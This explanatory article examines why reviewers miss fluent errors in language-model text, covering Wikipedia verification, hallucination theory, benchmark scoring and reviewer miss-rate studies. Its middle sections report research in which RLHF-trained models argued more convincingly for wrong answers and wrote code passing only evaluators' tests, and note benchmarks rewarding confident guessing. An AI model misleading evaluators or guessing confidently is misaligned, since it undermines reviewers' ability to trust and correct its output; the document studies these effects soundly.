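# Why human reviewers miss errors in fluent text written by language models

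## What is a confident error, and what does catching one involve?

A confident error is a false or unsupported statement that sounds as assured and polished as a true one. People have always made such errors, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now make them easy to produce. Much of the text these models write reaches a reviewer who must decide whether to accept it, such as a volunteer Wikipedia editor, a moderator on a question-and-answer site, a journal referee or a paid rater.

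A draft Wikipedia article on the La Bourdonnaye family, a noble house of Brittany, contained one such statement. It traced the family to a lordship in Trégomar, in the Côtes-d'Armor department of France, and cited page 147 of a nineteenth-century register of the Breton nobility. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page in January 2026 and found nothing there about the family. Page 147 covers families from Cadelac to Cado. The register mentions the La Bourdonnaye family on page 114, but not Trégomar, Lebleu wrote in a discussion reproduced by the search company Kagi (2026).

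Wikipedia editors call this "failed verification", meaning that the cited source does not contain the claim. The claim may still be true, and the family may well have come from Trégomar. The draft was a translation from French by a contributor to the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media presented the case as an error introduced by AI translation, but Lebleu's check cannot establish that. The model may have supplied the wrong page, the translator may have made a mistake, or the French article may already have contained the error.

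A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model further, partly on human judgments of sample answers, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Many chatbots can also search the web or read a document before they answer. A model without such a tool generates a citation the same way it generates the rest of the sentence. Even with one, it can link to a real page for a claim that the page does not contain.

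### What the reviewer has to do

To catch the La Bourdonnaye error, a reviewer must first notice that this sentence, among dozens in the article, needs checking, and nothing in its wording suggests that it does. In the discussion that Kagi reproduced, a volunteer who screens new drafts recalled accepting a few of the project's translations, which "seemed quite okay". The volunteer had not looked specifically for machine-translation faults and thought investigating them was not part of a screener's job. Staff at Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, audited their own participants' articles and recall in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that most of the edits they went on to revert had looked acceptable at a cursory reading.

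The reviewer then needs the source. In this case it was an old book in French, so checking it required a digitised copy and some knowledge of the language. If a source is behind a paywall or held by few libraries, the reviewer may have to stop.

To find the passage, Lebleu had to look beyond the cited page. The page number might simply have been wrong and the supporting text elsewhere in the book, so Lebleu also checked where the family does appear. A reviewer can stop reading once they find support, but until then they must decide how much longer to search, so an unsupported claim takes more work to settle.

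The reviewer then compares the draft's sentence with page 114. The sentence claims both that the family took its origin from a lordship and that the lordship was in Trégomar. A source can support part of a sentence and omit the rest, so the reviewer has to check each claim separately. Page 114 concerns the right family, and a hurried reader could see the name and move on without doing this.

The reviewer must then decide what to do, and the standard for that decision varies from place to place. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires the cited source to clearly support the material, and the editor who adds the material must show that it does. Lebleu therefore did not have to prove that the family came from somewhere else. An editor in that position can remove the sentence, look for a better source or send the question back to the author. When a passage is suspect, Wiki Education's staff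 ask its author to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph that supports it (Wiki Education, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026). A moderator on a programming site usually has to judge whether an answer works, which may require running the code or knowing the subject well.

Verifying a claim takes time and knowledge, and can require more effort than writing the text. Wiki Education concluded that its staff would spend far longer trying to verify a machine-written article than researching and writing one themselves.

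### Fluency, confidence, truth and provenance

Fluency is how easily people can read and understand a text. Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds, which depends on small choices such as writing "came from" instead of "may have come from". Chatbot prose is often both fluent and confident, but a text can have one quality without the other. For example, "The family may have come from Trégomar, though the register does not confirm it" is easy to read but expresses doubt. A clumsy translation can be hard to follow even when its wording sounds completely certain.

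Neither property shows whether a statement is true. Expressed confidence can still be informative if it rises and falls with accuracy. Calibration is the match between how sure a source sounds and how often it is right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of them. A chatbot that words a hundred answers with complete assurance but gets only eighty right is overconfident, and because its tone never varies, a reader cannot use the tone to pick out the twenty wrong ones.

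Knowing a text's provenance, meaning who or what wrote it, does not settle whether it is true either. People also put wrong page numbers in footnotes, and a model can write a correct and well-sourced sentence. Machine-written text is also not always as sober as the La Bourdonnaye draft. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns that models drift towards the language of advertising even when a user requests an encyclopedic tone. One of its examples, from 2023, is an article on an Ethiopian district that opens like a travel brochure. The guide stresses that these signs matter less than the deeper faults in content they may point to.

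Signs that a model wrote a passage can still help reviewers decide what to check. Wiki Education runs its participants' edits through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a passage, because its staff have found that flagged passages often fail verification. They treat a flag as a reason to check the sources, not as proof that a model wrote the text. If the author can show that the sources contain the claims, the text may stay. English Wikipedia also permits AI-assisted translation, so proof that a model had translated the La Bourdonnaye article would not by itself have settled whether to keep the sentence about Trégomar.

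Readers do not always keep such properties apart when they judge a text. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds of tasks. The evaluators often confused criteria that the researchers had listed separately, including correctness, consistency and groundedness (whether an answer rests on evidence). As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. The study describes this confusion usefully but provides only weak evidence about its cause. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring instruments from round to round, so the evaluators may have relied more on surface cues because the material was harder, the forms were new, or they were tired.

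### Two kinds of review

Reviewers meet machine-written text in two situations. The first is submission review, where a person hands in a text as their own and the reviewer decides whether to accept it, often without knowing whether a model wrote any of it. Draft screeners, journal referees and site moderators work this way. Authors do not always disclose that they used a model. According to the discussion in Kagi, a Wikipedia editor asked the founder of the translation project whether a model had helped to write his long defence of its quality control. He first called the question irrelevant, then acknowledged that he used models to draft and structure such replies.

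In output checking, the reviewer knows that the text came from a machine, usually because they requested it or are employed to rate it. The evaluators Oliveira and colleagues studied were doing this, as were the contributors to the translation project. According to one of the project's spreadsheets, which 404 Media quoted, contributors were to paste the opening of an article into Gemini or ChatGPT, keep only the suggestions that made it more readable, and leave the content alone unless they had checked that the model's version was correct.

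A sentence can go through both kinds of review, first by the translator and then by the volunteer who screens the draft, and they may compare it with different things. A translator who compares the English with the French original can confirm that the translation is faithful and still pass on a citation that never supported the claim, because finding that error requires opening the cited book.

Evidence about output checking does not necessarily apply to submission review, or vice versa. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has a view of how reliable it is, which leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. A referee who believes that a colleague wrote the manuscript has no machine to defer to, but may well defer to the colleague. A chatbot user who wrongly discards an answer also loses only a little time, while a moderator who wrongly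 rejects a contribution treats an honest author unfairly, and so may hesitate longer before rejecting anything. An experiment in which people rate answers under a ChatGPT label is therefore better evidence about chatbot users than about journal referees. Fluent wording might affect both groups in the same way, but researchers need to test this in each.

### Review as a detection task

In either situation, the reviewer flags or approves each item, and can err by flagging a correct one or approving a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong.

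| | Wrong answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Reviewer approves | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Error prevalence is the share of items in the queue that contain an error, here 20%. The miss rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer approves, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The catch rate is the remaining 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The error rate for readers who see only the approved answers is a separate measure. Of the 80 approved answers, 8 are wrong, or 10%.

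A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags everything never misses an error. The next table compares the same reviewer with two invented colleagues who receive the same 100 answers.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | Sound answers flagged (of 80) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
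| Stricter | 16 | 20 | 20% | 25% | about 6% |
| Better informed | 16 | 4 | 20% | 5% | 5% |

The stricter reviewer knows no more than the original one but flags answers on weaker suspicion. This halves the number of missed errors, but the reviewer now sends 20 sound answers back to their authors, and more than half of the flagged answers are sound. The better-informed reviewer, who might have the cited source open or know the subject, catches as many errors as the stricter one and rejects fewer sound answers than either of the others.

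Psychologists separate these two kinds of change with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise. It usually measures that ability with d′ (read "d-prime"), which equals z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. The original and the stricter reviewer both have a d′ of about 1.5, so they differ only in how readily they flag. The better-informed reviewer has a d′ of about 2.5. The formula assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for wrong and sound items, which is only roughly true of real reviewers.

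When more of the queue is wrong, more of what the reviewer approves will be wrong, even if the reviewer doesn't change. If p is the share of the queue that is wrong, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the wrong share of approved items is pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)). For the original reviewer, with a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, about 2% of approved items will be wrong if 5% of the queue is wrong. That rises to about 31% if half the queue is wrong. The calculation holds both rates fixed, but a real reviewer's rates may shift as the queue changes.

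All these figures depend on someone knowing which items are wrong. On a working site nobody has a full count of the misses, because a missed error looks like any other approved item. Researchers therefore plant known errors or have experts recheck a sample. They also have to choose what counts as an error. If the La Bourdonnaye family did come from Trégomar, flagging the sentence was a false alarm in a study that measures truth, but a correct catch in one that measures support from the cited source.

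## Why do language models state false things as smoothly as true ones?

A language model learns grammar and facts from the same training, but it learns grammar far more reliably. Spelling, sentence structure and an encyclopedic tone follow patterns that recur across millions of documents. A person's date of birth follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Even if the training text never gave the date, the model can still write a well-formed sentence that gives one.

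Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood generated by a language model a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to image recognition. Given enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels gave each animal's birthday instead, the program would keep making mistakes however many photographs it had, because nothing in a picture indicates the date.

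### How a guess becomes a plain statement

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

An unsupported answer looks no different from a well-supported one because of how a language model selects words. When asked for someone's birthday, the model gives most of the probability to dates. If the training text did not settle which date is right, that probability is spread across many dates, and the program picks one and prints it. The reader sees only "3 July", whether the model gave that date a probability of 1% or 99%.

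Models also repeat false statements from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even if every training document were true. They compare writing with a marking exercise in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the marking if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. The model's error rate as a writer, err, then has a minimum that depends on its error rate as a marker, err_iiv (for "is it valid"):

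err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. Standard training pushes δ towards zero. A model that is no better than a coin flip at marking birthdays as valid or erroneous has an err_iiv of one half, so the minimum approaches 100%.

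For facts that follow no pattern, they derive another minimum error rate, close to the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many facts appear just once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had no further training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact formula subtracts corrections, which come to about one percentage point with a billion training examples and no miscalibration. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear repeatedly in the training text.

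These results do not make hallucination inevitable. A program that outputs correct answers from a fixed set and "I don't know" for everything else never produces a falsehood, but it also doesn't reproduce the range of ordinary text, which is what base models are trained to do.

The proofs also do not specify what counts as valid. Kalai and Vempala (2024), whose framework the later analysis extends, define a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. *Innovation* (2026), a theory paper that uses the same framework, notes that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it generates a statement absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a true sentence about the La Bourdonnaye family would be a hallucination if Wikipedia lacked it.

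### Why "I don't know" scores nothing

Developers train a base model further so that it answers questions usefully, and this removes many errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors persist because of how the field grades models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a reply that contains a falsehood.

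OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The score in the last row of the table subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 points | −51 points |

On accuracy alone the older o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

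Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each benchmark question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

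The argument shows that guessing raises scores on these tests. It is weaker as an explanation of why any particular model guesses, because the researchers did not train the same model under two grading schemes and compare the results. OpenAI, where three of the four worked, released the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy, so developers do not always follow the incentive to maximize scores.

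### How well calibrated are the models?

A language model's internal probabilities may match how often it is right even when its wording does not. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score. Kalai and colleagues reprint this comparison from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4.

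In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated the scoring in each question. The models declined more questions as the credit for declining rose, but not nearly enough. Under scoring equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

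The researchers also had the model answer each question twice and give an answer only if the two agreed. For Gemini 3 Pro without scoring instructions, this cut right answers from 71% to 61% but raised the score, with one point deducted per wrong answer, from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this precaution.

SimpleQA includes very obscure questions, such as when a particular López de Santa Anna served as vice president, so the models may be less overconfident on everyday ones. Answers were also scored only as right, wrong or refused, so a model could not get credit for writing "I would guess".

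When a language model hedges, it does not always hedge the part that is wrong. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT said the letters could mean different things, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek named a group-buying scheme.

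### What human ratings can teach a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), another part of training, may affect tone more directly. People rate sample answers or choose the better of two. Collecting ratings is slow and expensive, so developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

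Training on human ratings would favour true answers if raters checked every claim, but raters in a hurry may approve answers that sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Hosking and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers if the answers are assertive. A reward model trained on such ratings will also favour assertive answers, and the language model will produce more of them.

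Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. Both models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

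For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

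Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then judged the question-answering outputs. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each item. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They could run the code and had ten minutes for each program. The researchers did not tell the evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers had already dropped recruits who agreed blindly with the model in a trial round, so the remaining evaluators were probably more careful than average.

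The miss rates below cover only the questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The last two columns give the share of all judgments that were wrong.

| Task and reward | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
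| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, yet evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. Greater leniency would also have led evaluators to reject fewer correct answers, but their overall error rate rose in all three settings, so the extra wrong answers they approved outnumbered any correct answers they no longer rejected.

The evaluators worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. The programming result, which comes from only ten evaluators, is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049).

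Wen and colleagues also found that after RLHF, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and offered evidence that evaluators found more convincing. Its programs became harder to read. One passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the version before RLHF. Because all of these features changed together, the experiment cannot show how much a confident tone contributed.

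### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll used GPT-4o, another language model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions, and it classified about 86–88% as insufficient.

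The reward model received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, without the story, so it could not tell whether an answer was right. The language model usually had no way to find the right answer either. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, their trained models settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

The programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The code truncated about a third of the problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which alone could have encouraged dense programs that people struggle to read.

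Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model and gave both programs the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not rerun the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment.

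They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs complicates this explanation. When they kept the newer model and cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference. They did not establish which, partly because they lacked computing time.

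Wen and his co-authors replied that the restrictions were part of the design. They argued that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, so they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate these conditions. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention these choices, and that the judges in the earlier experiments it drew on had other information to help them. An appendix to the paper does list the reward model's inputs, without the story, but the method description does not discuss the omission.

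The reply reasonably describes hurried rating. It does less to justify training a model on questions it mostly cannot answer, since developers would normally try to avoid that.

The human results still hold for these particular models. Evaluators who had the passage in front of them missed far more errors after the model had trained against a reward that could not check the facts. In a follow-up, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and programs. Accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators far less, which fits this reading.

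The experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect would be as large. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems optimised for user feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how much this happens when developers train on hired raters' judgments.

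### From invented references to unsupportive ones

The rarity of some facts doesn't easily explain why models have often invented references, because authors publicise their work and a title tends to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, and all were wrong.

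A chatbot with web search can copy a title and address from a page it has retrieved, which should make invented references rarer. But it may still make claims that the page doesn't support.

Quotations can mislead in the same way. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a model had to say whether the Belphins, characters in a story, were robots or aliens. Both before and after RLHF, it wrongly chose aliens and supported its answer with selected fragments of the story. Human reviewers noted that the quotation in the earlier answer did not rule out robots, but they accepted the quotations in the later answer as the evidence needed.

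Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, but they do not count invented references separately from real ones that don't support the claim. The argument that models have shifted from inventing references to misciting real ones therefore rests mainly on how search tools work, and the size of the shift is uncertain. Wiki Education's checks show that miscited sources remain a practical problem. A reviewer can usually expose an invented reference by searching for its title, but must read a real one to find that the claim is missing.

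## How often do reviewers miss errors in machine-written text?

Researchers who gave people wrong outputs from language models recorded miss rates of about 30% to 75%. Their experiments were small and differed in the kind of error, how much time people had and whether they could look anything up. Years before ChatGPT, medical referees also missed most of the errors in papers by human authors.

### Programmers checking ChatGPT in 2023

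Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They compared the replies with the accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials, and found incorrect information in 52% of the replies. That figure is dated, because the free ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models have replaced, but the findings about the people who checked the answers may have lasted better.

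A computer would report few of these errors by itself. More than half of the incorrect answers contained a conceptual error, usually because ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. Most code errors were in the logic (48%) or the use of ready-made functions (39%). In a logic error, for example, ChatGPT might write a loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above 10, which is impossible. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which typically stop a program from running.

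Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then judged a sample of the answers. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight sampled questions incorrectly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one from Stack Overflow, in random order and matching format, and rated the correctness of both on a five-point scale. They could run the code, search the web and read documentation, but could not visit Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes and completed about five questions, spending roughly four minutes on each pair of answers. They failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time.

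That percentage comes from few judgments, as the participants rated only 56 pairs of answers between them. If they rated wrong ChatGPT answers in proportion to how many were in the set, they judged about 35 of them, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points either way. Kabir and colleagues do not report how often participants rejected correct answers, so readers cannot tell how suspicious the participants were in general.

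The participants had some advantages. They could skip unfamiliar topics, and four of them looked for errors by comparing the two answers, which a moderator with a single answer cannot do. But they had little time. The researchers' own labelling of the 517 answers took about 216 hours of work, or 25 minutes per answer, although this included grading each sentence for qualities such as relevance. When two of the researchers first labelled the same 20 answers independently, their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.83 on a later batch, after they had discussed their differences and revised their definitions.

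In interviews afterwards, seven of the twelve participants said that logical explanations and thorough, easy-to-read solutions had made them believe wrong answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, and two mentioned how closely ChatGPT imitated a human answer. The researchers noticed that participants often missed errors when checking an answer meant running code or reading long documentation. Participants could tell which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, so at least some misses came from people who knew a machine had written the text.

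These explanations are weak evidence of cause, because people do not always know what persuaded them. But the explanations do fit some measured differences in wording. Kabir and colleagues used word-counting software to compare 2,000 ChatGPT answers with human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT's answers sounded surer mainly because they used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and not because they used more words of certainty, such as "always".

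### A wrong conclusion after sound reasoning

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a newer model and a simpler kind of error. Twenty-four people who worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration each judged 15 outputs from GPT-5. The questions came from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess applicants' critical thinking. In one, GPT-5 had to decide whether a passage's claim that freedom of speech is important in modern society assumed that free speech had not always been important to democracy. It answered that the assumption was unnecessary because the passage concerned only the present.

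In seven of the 15 outputs, the researchers planted an error in the final yes-or-no conclusion and left the reasoning intact. A participant could therefore catch the error without a source by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning. The study reports no time limit.

Friedman and colleagues grouped the outputs as short, medium or long and used a statistical model to estimate how often participants judged them correctly. Estimated accuracy on the wrong outputs was 25% for short ones, 54% for medium and 31% for long, compared with 71–81% on the correct ones. The table shows these estimates as miss rates and false-alarm rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

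| Output length | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% (58–87%) | 29% (15–47%) |
| Medium | 46% (29–64%) | 19% (12–28%) |
| Long | 69% (51–83%) | 21% (7–46%) |

Participants flagged about a quarter of the wrong short outputs and slightly more of the correct ones, so their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was roughly zero. The estimated d′ was about 1.0 for medium outputs and 0.3 for long ones, but the intervals are wide, and the one for medium outputs overlaps both of the others.

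Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot" that gives readers enough reasoning to examine without overwhelming them. Their design cannot establish this, because each question had only one output, which the researchers sorted into one of three length groups afterwards. Only seven outputs were wrong, and the results would look the same if the medium group happened to contain the most obvious contradictions.

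The researchers' statistical model gave each question its own baseline difficulty. That helps to show how uncertain the estimates are, but with so few wrong outputs, the researchers cannot tell whether an output's length helped reviewers or the question was just easy. For future work, they recommend a better test that would present the same content at different lengths, such as 50, 100 and 150 words. The longest output in their study had only 150 words, so even if length did explain the result, it would not carry over to answers of several pages.

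The high miss rates are also hard to interpret. Some participants noticed that the conclusion did not follow from the reasoning, and one wrote of "a switch at the end". Others may have followed the sound reasoning and skimmed the last line, or judged the output mainly by its reasoning. The experiment had no group that answered the questions without GPT-5, so we can't tell how many errors came from the difficulty of the questions. A planted contradiction also differs from a model's own mistake, since a model that reaches a wrong conclusion often produces arguments for it, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

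### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Knowing the subject should help a reviewer, but these experiments provide little direct evidence of how much. Kabir and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each topic and found no significant link between familiarity and missed errors. With so few judgments, the researchers could have detected only a large difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard diagnostic scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

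| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. In those cases, even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time. A radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong rating, so the share of wrong ratings is not quite a miss rate. The suggestion was a category with no explanation, so the experiment measures deference to a supposed machine and does not show how experts respond to persuasive prose.

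Experts can find errors that take knowledge of their field to recognise. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions, at first without a list of error types to look for. All ten identified some type of incorrect answer. Many recognised that the model had misunderstood a basic scientific principle or confused two technical concepts, which a reader outside the field could easily overlook. Some wrong answers also included background or speculation that obscured the main error and made it harder to verify. The study was designed to classify errors, so it does not report how often the experts missed them.

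Expertise may help most when the reviewer also has the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), clinicians rated summaries that an AI system and other clinicians had written from simulated patient records. According to one AI summary, a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. A rater who checked the full record found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. The false explanation was medically plausible, so knowledge of diabetes alone would probably not have exposed it.

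### What referees missed in papers by people

Journal referees, who are usually specialists, provide a baseline from before language models, when people wrote the papers they reviewed. In a study published in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. No reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later history.

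The researchers removed the authors' names from some copies and asked some reviewers to sign their reports, but neither change affected how many weaknesses reviewers found. One group received the paper as an ordinary review request, without knowing about the study. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, which makes it less likely that the artificial setting caused the low catch rate.

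A larger trial had similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study and had three weeks for each. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures of peer review. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70% of the major errors. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference.

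Such figures may overstate how many errors reviewers fail to notice, because the researchers could count only the errors that reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the rest. This cannot explain all of the misses, since reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

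Referees also miss faults that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A high miss rate for machine-written text therefore does not by itself show that such text is unusually hard to review.

### Fabricated references at NeurIPS

Fabricated references have also passed review at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading meeting in AI research. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 references that they consider fabricated. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

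About 1% of the scanned papers were affected. The company's report gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53. It also puts the growth in submissions, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, at more than 220%, but the increase is about 128%.

Some of the fake references could be spotted without detection software. One listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several had identification numbers that ended in a row of Xs. Polished wording could hardly have hidden these from anyone who read them, so the most likely explanation is that referees did not read the reference lists closely. Other references were more convincing. One credited a 2002 article on the Poisson equation to Étienne Pardoux and Alexander Veretennikov, who have often published together on that subject, and gave a journal, volume and page numbers, but the title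 matched none of their publications.

A few cases are less clear. One entry referred to a real paper but left out two of its authors, added another and named the wrong conference. Either a language model or a careless person could have made these mistakes. The total therefore depends partly on how GPTZero distinguished invented references from badly copied ones, and the company has a commercial interest in finding many invented references.

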